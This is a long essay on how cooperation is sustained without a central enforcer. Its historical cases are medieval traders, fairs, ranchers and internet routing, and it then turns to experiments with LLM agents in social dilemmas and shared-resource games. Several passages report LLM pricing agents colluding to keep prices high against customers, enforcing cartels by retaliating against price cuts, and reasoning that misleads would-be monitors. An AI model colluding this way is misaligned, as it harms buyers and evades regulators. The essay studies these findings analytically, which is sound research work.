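The best-known historical example of such a boycott is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily sell them, report a lower price than they had received and keep the difference. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) argues that the merchants formed a coalition whose members hired agents from within the group, passed on news of dishonesty by letter and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. On this account, an agent who robbed one merchant stood to lose the business of them all.

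The evidence comes from papers kept by a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. After others accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi's money, he complained in one letter that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. In another, he wrote that nobody in those lands would go into business with him.

The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute almost every part of this. They first argued, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), that the Maghribis enforced their contracts mainly through the legal system. The published version, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), says the traders combined reputation with courts, much as European merchants did, and that the surviving documents can't show which mattered more. In their reading, Abūn was accused in court, and gossip about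 him only supplemented the accusation.

In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Greif replies that the "court" in the translation is a *majlis*, a word for any hall where people gathered. He never denied that the Maghribis used courts, and says that courts even helped reputation work by making misconduct public. But the secondary works his critics cite together contain only four legal disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in a Muslim one. His earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), reports that legal activity of any kind takes up less than 1% of the documents' content.

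Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the papers are a biased sample. This objection is somewhat persuasive for Muslim courts, whose records would have been kept elsewhere. It is weaker for Jewish courts, because court papers are the largest group of historical documents in the store and deal mainly with marriages, divorces and inheritances. Greif's argument about agents seems stronger, though we can't tell from a handful of cases how often the boycott worked.

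Even on Greif's account, the Maghribis were hardly strangers. They shared a religion and a social circle, and the news travelled because they were already writing to one another. Abūn's case also shows that when gossip serves as the record, an accusation can do lasting damage even after it is answered. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared himself of the charge but had little success in rebuilding his business network.

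### Judges who could not compel

As markets grew, traders could no longer rely on letters between acquaintances. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model how a judge with no police could keep merchants honest even if no two of them ever met twice. The model is inspired by the fairs of Champagne, now in north-eastern France, which were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century.

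1. Before a deal, each merchant can pay the judge to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and either may cheat.
3. A victim who made the enquiry beforehand can pay to lodge a complaint.
4. The judge establishes the truth and awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge can't force payment, but records a refusal, and merchants who learn of it will not deal honestly with the cheat again.

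Suppose an honest deal earns each merchant 1 and cheating earns 7. An enquiry costs 1/3 and a complaint costs 3. The judge awards 3 in damages, but moving wealth between distant towns wastes half of it, so the cheat has to give up 6. That leaves him with 1, the same as an honest trader. If he refuses to pay, he loses all his later deals, each worth 2/3 after the cost of an enquiry. At a continuation probability of 0.9 he can expect nine of them, worth 6 in total, so paying is just worthwhile and he would refuse to pay a higher award. The damages also just cover the victim's cost of complaining, so the victim would not complain if the award were lower.

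Only merchants who looked up a partner's record before a deal can complain to the judge if that partner cheats them. These enquiries help deter cheating against all merchants, so each merchant might otherwise leave them to others. But a merchant who skips the enquiry has no protection in the deal at hand, and his partner will cheat him. The rule solves the second-order free-rider problem because the judge sells general deterrence and individual protection together.

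Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who can extort bribes by threatening to report false debts. Merchants can resist if each expects that paying once will lead to endless demands, because a judge whose customers stay away earns nothing. The researchers concede that it is harder to prevent bribes from guilty merchants, who would willingly pay to conceal a judgment.

The model fits the history of the Champagne fairs poorly. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) shows that the judges at the fairs were officials of the counts of Champagne. By the 1260s these officials, called wardens, could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal to higher courts, as one from Genoa did in Paris in 1306, and could often take a case to town or church courts instead. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North,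 & Weingast* (Almendares, 2025) also notes doubts about whether the law merchant, the private rules these judges supposedly applied, ever existed as a legal code.

The fairs' success depended on their rulers. After Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, the king's officers arrested Flemish merchants, seized their goods and repeatedly extorted money from Italians, and within about thirty years the fairs were in serious decline. But the counts' power had stopped at their borders, so when Piacenzans robbed merchants in Italy on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count had to rely on much the same sanction as the judge in the model. He threatened to ban every Piacenzan from the fairs unless the victims got compensation. The fairs are therefore evidence that exclusion can help a court act beyond its territory, but not that it can replace the court.

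### Ranchers with a courthouse nearby

In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied disputes over straying cattle in Shasta County, in northern California, where modern courts were available. The county had two legal regimes. In "closed range" a rancher was liable for damage his cattle did on a neighbour's land, even if he had not been careless, while in "open range" he usually was not liable.

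The distinction made little difference to how neighbours behaved. Nearly everyone thought that an owner should look after his animals and make good any damage they did, regardless of the law. People put up with small losses and kept rough track of who owed whom. They might settle a debt by feeding a stray for a few days or helping to mend a fence. If an owner kept being careless, his neighbours complained to him, then gossiped about him, and then threatened to harm the animals or actually harmed them. People saw suing a neighbour over trespass as a last resort, and as bad form even then.

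The ranchers could manage this because they expected to live beside each other for years and dealt with each other in many ways, so they had chances to repay a favour or a slight. Ellickson limited his conclusion to such close-knit groups. When a car hit a cow that had wandered onto a road, the driver and the owner were often strangers, and they turned to insurers and lawyers. Whether the ranchers relied on norms or on law therefore depended on whom they were dealing with.

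### How the internet finds its way

The internet has no neighbourhood of this kind. It consists of more than 75,000 separately run networks belonging to phone companies, universities, banks and many others. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find paths to one another.

1. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it holds.
2. Each neighbour may pass the announcement on, after adding its own number to the list of networks along the path.
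3. A network that hears of several routes to the same block chooses one, usually on commercial grounds first and then by the length of the path.
4. If one announcement covers a smaller block inside a larger one, routers always follow the smaller one for those addresses.

Using BGP is a convention that nobody has to enforce, because a network that used a different protocol would cut itself off. Announcing only true routes is not self-enforcing in this way, and BGP in its original form had no means of checking whether an announcement was true.

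In February 2008 the Pakistani government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom created a dead-end route to 256 of YouTube's addresses, intended for users in Pakistan, but the route leaked to PCCW, a larger carrier in Hong Kong, which passed it on to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing those addresses as part of a block of 1,024, and routers chose the false route because they prefer routes to smaller blocks. Much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours. YouTube's engineers announced even smaller blocks to win back the traffic, and PCCW eventually cut off the false route.

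PCCW could have prevented this by checking what its customer announced. But checking takes work and mostly benefits other networks' users, so it is at least partly a social dilemma. The usual threat against a neighbour that behaves badly is to refuse to exchange traffic with it, but doing so also hurts the refusing network's own customers.

A group of network operators responded in 2014 with the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, or MANRS. Operators who join must filter out false announcements from their own customers, keep their contact details up to date so that others can reach them in an emergency, and publish the routes they intend to announce. The norms also recommend blocking traffic with forged sender addresses. About a thousand operators have joined, and the main penalty for failing to comply is removal from the membership list. Ben Du and colleagues checked members' behaviour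 in 2022 and found that over 95% met the requirement to register their routes and over 83% met the filtering requirement. Members did better than other networks, but this may be because careful operators are more likely to join.

MANRS sets out what operators should do, and the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) gives them a shared record to check announcements against. Five regional registries record who holds which addresses, and a holder can use their systems to sign a statement of which network may announce a block and how small the announced pieces may be. Other networks can then classify an announcement as valid, invalid or unknown, and drop the invalid ones. If YouTube had signed such a statement for its block of 1,024 addresses and PCCW had checked announcements against it, the false route would not have spread beyond PCCW.

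Signing protects a network only if others check, and checking is useful only if others have signed. Large carriers did much to break this deadlock. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from other networks in 2019, and most of the biggest carriers followed. Because so much traffic crosses their networks, each could protect many users by itself. Signed records first covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older kind of internet address, in May 2024, and still did in 2026. Doug Madory of the monitoring company Kentik found that classifying a route as invalid cut its spread by half to two-thirds.

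That still leaves many routes without a record and many networks that don't check. The signed statement also covers only the origin of a route, so an attacker can pass the test by putting the rightful network's number at the end of an invented path. Records that would expose such paths are at a much earlier stage.

Governments acted late on routing security, and mostly began with their own networks. The Dutch government gave itself until the end of 2024 to use RPKI on its networks. American agencies lagged behind private companies, partly because they first had to agree contracts with the regional registry. In September 2024 the White House published a plan urging them to catch up. In June 2024 the Federal Communications Commission had proposed that broadband providers draw up routing security plans and that the nine largest report their progress. The European Union went further in October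 2024 and required cloud companies and some other digital services to follow best practice in routing security.

Most of the progress therefore came before any general legal duty, but it was slow. Eleven years passed between the failure at YouTube and AT&T's decision. The remaining networks include many small ones with little to gain from the effort, and a legal duty would help most with these.

### Names, records and keepers

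A record is useless if a cheat can start again under another name. On a website where anyone can open a new account, someone with a bad reputation is never worse off than a newcomer, because they can always become one. Wolitzky describes a remedy by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, in which newcomers have to accept poor terms until they have proved themselves. This makes starting again less attractive to cheats, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers. Routing mostly avoids that drawback because the registries issue network numbers and addresses, so an operator can't invent new ones at will. The fairs stopped cheats from returning under new names by controlling who came in.

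People must also be willing to report what happened. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own, so a cheated buyer had a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings. Someone needed the authority to make that change, just as someone had to decide that only merchants who had enquired could complain.

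The keeper of a record then becomes a point of failure. In January 2024 an intruder logged into Orange Spain's account at the European registry, which had a weak password, and signed false statements about the company's addresses. Networks that checked the records followed them and rejected Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost their connection for several hours. A registry that made such changes deliberately could do the same to any network in its region. It doesn't fine or imprison anyone, but as more networks rely on its records, its power to change an entry comes closer to a regulator's power to punish.

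## Do AI agents cooperate when nobody forces them to?

Companies now use large language models (LLMs) to negotiate, trade and set prices, and these models increasingly deal with models used by other parties. An LLM agent is a model set up to choose actions over time to pursue a goal. Groups of LLM agents can agree on a shared name for something without outside help, but this doesn't require any agent to give anything up. Their record is more mixed in social dilemmas, where an agent can gain at the group's expense.

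Tewolde and colleagues used CoopEval to compare six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected over 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other by a dollar.

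When the agents played once with no further rules, five of the six models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually took a free ride. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements:

1. Repetition. After each round, the same players meet again with probability 0.8, and they can see their last three rounds.
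2. Reputation. Agents get a new random partner each round and can see that partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
3. Mediation. Each agent proposes a mediator, which is a published plan for playing on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. The agents vote on the proposals, and each then decides whether to delegate or to play for itself.
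4. Contracts. Each agent proposes payments between the players that depend on what they do. The agents vote, and each then decides whether to accept the winning contract.

A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of the one who delegates if the other doesn't. Against a player who delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against a player who doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting. So delegating is never worse than defecting, and sometimes better.

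A good contract could require a lone defector to give the cooperator 1.5 points, which leaves both with 1.5. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, with 2 points rather than 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector. This works like a regulator's fine, except that the victim gets the points.

In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among selfish players at a continuation probability of 0.8. Everyone defecting is also still an equilibrium, because players can ignore the mediator or reject the contract. The table shows average earnings, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

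| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. But the gains were unequal. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" here. Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by letting down a cooperative partner, contracts were the only arrangement that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen to hunt stag.

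### What selection does

The last column of the table comes from replicator dynamics. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let those that earned more become more common, as they would if users kept switching to whichever agent did best.

With no arrangement in place, selection worked as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts. GPT-4o earned an average of −0.13 because it occasionally cooperated, while the other models, which could exploit it, earned between 0.09 and 0.14. As GPT-4o disappeared, the others had no model left to exploit, and their earnings fell too.

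Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection favoured cooperation instead. Models that cooperated reliably earned more with one another than erratic models did with anyone, so they spread. Gemini with reasoning would have earned 0.97 against the final populations under repetition, and GPT-4o would have earned 0.64. Competition pushed the same six models towards defection or cooperation, depending on whether a defector could keep its gains. This undermines any version of the race-to-the-bottom argument in which competition itself is the cause. It does not undermine the version with four premises, because these arrangements make the last premise false by giving the players a way to bind one another.

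However, selection was limited to six general-purpose models. A company with money at stake might train an agent specifically to exploit the others, and CoopEval did not test such an agent.

Mediation and contracts also relied on software that always carried out the mediator's published plan and transferred the points a contract required. Real companies would need somebody to hold the money or compel payment. The agents were in much the same position as the water users of Los Angeles, who negotiated their own limits but needed judges to make them binding.

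Repetition requires no such party, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition is the most encouraging result for decentralised systems, although repetition works only for partners who keep meeting.

### Records of strangers

Reputation is supposed to sustain cooperation when partners change, but the agents used it badly. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as reciprocity requires. But they were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models also defected at least half the time in the first round, so many agents had a bad record from the start.

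Cooperation fell when agents had the fuller record, even though it lets an agent distinguish a partner who cheated from one who was punishing a cheat. It also fell when agents saw more past rounds or were more likely to play again, although expecting more rounds should make a good reputation more valuable.

Tewolde and colleagues could not apply their selection model to reputation, but an older experiment combined selection with reputation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of one model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each round, a donor gives up as many units as it likes, and the recipient gets double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a generous donor can gain only if later partners see its record and reward it. Donors see what the recipient gave last time, what the recipient's partner had given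 the time before, and the donation one step before that.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next game. Over ten generations, donations rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. Among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, donations rose in some runs and then collapsed.

Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In the two failed runs, the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its units, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold to survive. Five runs are too few to establish where the threshold is, but we would expect one in a game with both a good and a bad equilibrium.

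In one version of the game, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. The students in Muscat and Athens similarly gained nothing from being able to punish.

The two experiments produced conflicting results on whether records help. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last gift, cooperation among Claude agents grew less, so the rest of the record had been useful. In CoopEval, similar information did harm, possibly because its agents had to work out how to use the record alone, while Vallinder and Hughes's donors could read advice from successful predecessors. If so, a record may be of little use to agents until they share a norm for interpreting it.

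### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

Some researchers have worried that training models to reason makes them worse at cooperating. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which players chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven agents played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each to contribute or keep. The prompts explained the payoffs but gave the agents no goal.

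Older models without special training in reasoning contributed a lot. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, DeepSeek-V3 gave 14.3 and GPT-4o gave 13.7. OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed less, averaging 9.2 for o1-preview and 5.4 for o1-mini, which gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time.

The cooperative models hardly punished anyone. DeepSeek-V3 punished once for every 20 rewards it gave, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. In Gürerk's later experiments, contributions collapsed when people could only reward one another. The cooperative models kept contributing, but their groups contained no free riders, so it's unclear how they would have responded to one.

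A third reasoning model, o3-mini, however, contributed more as it put more effort into reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 12.6 at the highest. Yet at the highest setting it earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Each token spent on punishment destroyed three more, and the agents lost more to punishment than they had gained by contributing.

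CoopEval further weakens the case against reasoning, because two of its models that don't reason before answering, Gemini without reasoning and Qwen, defected as readily as the rest. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on examples of written-out reasoning. The instructions also differed. CoopEval told its agents to maximise their own points, and an agent that obeys will defect in a one-shot dilemma. So the results may reflect the agents' instructions as much as how they think.

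Anagnou and Salge raise a related problem with the whole field, that experimenters decide what the agents have at stake. A company might tell its purchasing agent to bargain hard, while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim earns points, so a payoff table can't predict which one the agent will follow.

### Cooperating against the buyer

In the cases so far, cooperation has been the good outcome because everyone affected was a player. But when shops keep their prices high together, they solve a social dilemma among themselves while their customers pay more. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars.

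Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites research on German petrol stations. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36% after they adopted pricing algorithms, though the algorithms, which were not language models, could not communicate with one another.

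LLM agents can also collude to keep prices up, at least in small groups. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that gave weight to future profits charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The markup was 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing an LLM agent with a different kind of learning algorithm broke up the collusion, because the algorithm could not interpret the LLM agent's cooperative pricing.

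High prices don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel, however. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next move with the same rival's move in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that enforces the cartel will cut its price too.

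Of nine prompted LLM pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 passed this test. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas an agent maximising only its current profit would have cut its price by about a third as much. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models discussed price wars in their reasoning but never started one, so a regulator who read that reasoning would have suspected the wrong agents.

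Tran and Yu also trained two versions of a small model. The first trained against a rival that copied its last price, and learned to keep its price high. The second trained against a rival that often undercut it, and learned to match the cuts. When each version then played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and made about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so nobody could have told the pairs apart by their prices. The first pair ignored price cuts, so either agent could have gained by undercutting the other. The second pair responded to cuts, but this made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

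The difference affects what a regulator should do. Competition authorities often recommend sealed bids, because a cartel member can then undercut the others before they notice. Sealed bids would weaken a cartel held together by retaliation, but they wouldn't stop agents that overcharge regardless of what their rivals do. Competition law may not cover either case, because it targets agreements between people.

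In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared three remedies for collusion among agents running DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Making the agents expect to pay damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor worked best. The warning's limited effect fits Hardin's distrust of appeals to conscience. Although newcomers ruined the beach at Mawelle, they help customers when sellers collude.

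Regulators can also put colluding sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes leniency programmes, which give immunity to the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in 2016, while the other members of its cartel paid €2.93 billion in total. The paper suggests similar rewards for AI agents that report collusion. It also warns that penalising every kind of coordination would discourage useful coordination, which current detection methods struggle to distinguish from collusion.

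Collusion therefore creates a need for regulation even when agents can cooperate unaided. The better the sellers' agents become at cooperating with each other, the more their customers need somebody to stop them, because the customers can't retaliate. Agents that can't cooperate unaided need different help, such as trustworthy records and binding contracts.

### Who would keep the records?

Who could provide that help depends on where the agents meet. A company can govern all the agents it owns. In a marketplace that several companies share, Reid and colleagues expect most of the help to come from the agreed framework. It can verify which company each agent belongs to, keep a log that nobody can secretly alter, and provide reputation scores and a way to enforce promises. A marketplace operator that can suspend agents for breaking its rules is a private regulator, although its customers can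 leave.

Nobody on the open internet has that position. An agent with a bad record can come back under a new name, and Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could alter a model by 1% and present it as a new agent. One owner can also run many agents that vouch for one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to an accountable owner, so that a hundred endorsements from one owner count as one.

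The technical standards for such identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues them. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify anyone else's. Reid and colleagues compare this with the certificates that let a browser check it has reached the right website. Those certificates became almost universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but report that none has taken it on.

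Let's Encrypt is a hopeful precedent for decentralised systems because it spread without the power to fine anybody. Like Oliver and Marwell's lighthouse, an identity service can be worthwhile even if only one sufficiently interested party pays for it. But agents are harder to keep track of than websites. When an owner withdraws an agent's authority, everyone who might deal with that agent has to find out, and identities that expire quickly are awkward for agents that run for months.

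Governments could also increase the demand for agent identities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) summarises proposals from a workshop the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They include standard agent IDs, registries of models, continuous monitoring and a system for reporting incidents. Liability law, insurance and public purchasing rules would give companies a reason to take part. It is less clear who should do all this, and the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, which announces a follow-up seminar, lists that question among the topics for discussion.

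Contracts increased cooperation the most in CoopEval, but they are harder to supply than identities. A smart contract, a program that makes agreed payments automatically, could hold a deposit from each company and pay it out when one side breaks its promise. This works if the program can observe what happened and both sides meant the same thing by the agreement. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the same entry as 18 crates for 3 July. The program could release the money on either date, but someone else would have to decide who was owed it.

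## Can AI agents look after a shared resource and police one another?

When many agents draw on one pool of computing power or one energy reserve, what each takes today affects how much is left for all of them tomorrow. A coffee order, by contrast, ties two companies together only until delivery. Most of the evidence on how agents manage shared resources comes from simulated commons, but since January 2026 researchers have also been able to observe a social network built for AI agents.

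### A lake with a hundred fish

The best-known simulation is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 fish. Whatever they leave after each harvest doubles before the next one, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10, the remaining 50 fish grow back to 100, and the agents can repeat this indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third round when they try to take 60.

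One agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose it takes 20 fish while the others take 10 each. The next round starts with 80 fish, so the group must take 30 instead of 50 to let the lake refill, which means 4 fewer for each agent. Over the two rounds, the greedy agent ends up 6 fish ahead and each of the other four ends up 4 behind.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study kept the resource going, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. Telling the agents what would happen if everyone fished above a certain amount improved the results.

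Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Borah ran a similar game in which four equal agents share a pool of $120, and five of the six models in the main comparison preserved it for all 12 rounds in every run. However, agents have less incentive to take from this pool than from the lake. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point but reduces every agent's share of what remains by 0.75 points, so the taker gains only 0.25 points in that round.

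### When the reserve refills too slowly

Restraint is also easier when the resource is plentiful. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) varied how fast a shared energy reserve recovered. Four copies of one model each managed the electricity of a user who needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and had 7.25 kWh to spare by day. Together the users were 11 kWh short each round, and the models could draw on a reserve that held up to 60 kWh. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, at a peak rate set to 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round.

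Each agent was told to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group. The agents could not talk to one another or see what the others took. They could see the reserve's current state, but no record of past withdrawals.

Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 preserved the reserve when it could regain the 11 kWh they needed each round, and overdrew it when it couldn't. When it could regain at most 9.17 kWh a round, it ran almost empty in 29 of 30 runs. The decline sped up because the reserve regained less as it emptied. It regained 9.17 kWh in a round when it held 30 kWh, about 6.9 kWh when it held 15, and nothing once empty. Over 90% of the shortage came in the second half of the 24 rounds, and it affected the same agents that had overdrawn the reserve.

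The agents could have avoided this by using slightly less energy. The initial gap was 1.83 kWh a round, so each of the four needed to save about half a kWh, or 5% of its nightly use, plus a little more to allow for wear on the storage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner choosing one policy for all four agents would have preserved the reserve. They estimated that four selfish agents would also have preserved it if each valued the next round at 95% of the present one, but at 90% would have drained it much as the models did.

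This differs from Hardin's pasture, where selfishness alone causes ruin. The models behaved as if they were impatient, though they may instead have failed to coordinate or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. More reasoning effort greatly reduced overuse by Gemini, but not by GPT or Grok.

### Voting on a norm

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a fishing game in which agents can agree on a limit, which the agents with the energy reserve had no way to do. In each round, an agent decides how hard to fish and whether to give up some of its own payoff to punish another agent. It also sees how some of the others have fared. The agents then propose rules in plain language and vote on them. They have no payoff table, so they must learn the effects of their actions from experience. A group fails if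 the fish run out or an agent starves, and runs last at most 50 rounds.

The researchers then tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B without the vote, without the information about others' results, or without either. The last figure below follows from the other averages they report.

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Others' results only | 17.6 |
| A vote only | 27.1 |
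| Both | about 23 |

Voting helped more than learning from others. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes imitate short-term winners, who in a fishery may be the ones taking too much. The benefit of voting depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, while groups of the other two models lasted 32.3.

A norm of restraint can also go too far. Where fish bred quickly, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms caught so little that agents starved. Like the players in Ostrom's laboratory commons, they needed to agree on the right total to take, and goodwill alone was not enough to work it out.

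These agents could police one another, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well they did it. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off in groups of simple programmed agents, where cooperation then collapsed faster, but they did not repeat that test with language models.

### Writing the law

In that game, a rule was a sentence that agents could ignore. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the rules binding. The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, uses the same lake. Each of the five agents needs 7 fish a round, and one that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. After each harvest, the agents make law as follows:

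1. They discuss what to do.
2. Each may write a law as a short computer program, which can cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or remove a member.
3. The simulation tries the law out on a copy of the current situation and gives the voters a summary that lists any immediate effects.
4. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again automatically in every later round.

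Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without the power to make laws. A community survived intact if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. When the lake could yield 50 fish a round and the agents needed only 35, lawmaking raised the share of communities that survived intact from 52.5% to 75%.

In 15 of the 40 matched pairs of runs, only one version survived intact, and in 12 of those it was the version with laws. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and with six independent comparisons, at least one p-value would fall below .05 by chance about a quarter of the time. Correcting for this raises the p-value to .211. Lawmaking may well have helped, but 40 pairs of runs are too few to show that it did.

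Laws brought no clear benefit under scarcity. When the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 65, 5% of communities survived intact with or without laws. When it shrank to 56, none did without laws and 2.5% did with them. At that capacity the lake yielded 28 fish a round, exactly enough for four agents, so a community without savings had to lose a member or overfish.

### Why the vote was the obstacle

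Of the 2,171 laws the agents proposed across the three lakes, 17% would have exiled an agent named in the summary. Only 1.6% of these exile proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

Part of the reason is that, in the harshest lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named victims would have removed at least two agents at once. With five voters, a law that removes two needs the votes of all three remaining agents, unless a victim supports it. Victims voted in favour 6% of the time, and the agents who would have remained did so 18% of the time. Only one of the 91 proposals passed.

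To find out what put voters off, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and varied when it would remove an agent. When it removed a named agent at once, 8% of votes were in favour. When it would remove an agent only in a later round and the summary showed no victim, 55% were. Two-thirds of the voters who read a one-sentence description of the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not simply missed what the law would do. Showing voters the full program instead of a description lowered support for both versions but left a wide gap between them. An immediate removal that named nobody won only 15%, so the delay mattered more than the anonymity.

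Long-lived human commons use something similar. Törbel's winter-hay rule limited every herd before anyone knew whose cow would have to stay in the valley. But a general rule adopted too late may not save anyone. In Rehm's harshest lake, all seven communities that first removed a member in the opening three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that waited until halfway or later. Healthier communities may have been more able to act early, which could explain some of the difference.

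The vote was not the only obstacle. When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone, every exile law took effect, yet intact survival reached only 15%, and the difference from 2.5% could be due to chance. The single lawmaker also passed slightly fewer laws in total than the majority had, so the test did not isolate the effect of removing the vote.

Two other changes each raised intact survival to 27.5%. In the first, the agents could reason at greater length, and all 11 successful communities had removed members. In the second, the community started with 100 units in a shared treasury, and ten of the 11 successful communities kept all five agents. Rehm counts a community as intact whether or not it removed members, as long as nobody starved. Since a modest reserve could make exile unnecessary, it is hard to call the agents' reluctance to exile one another a defect.

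### One agent with more power

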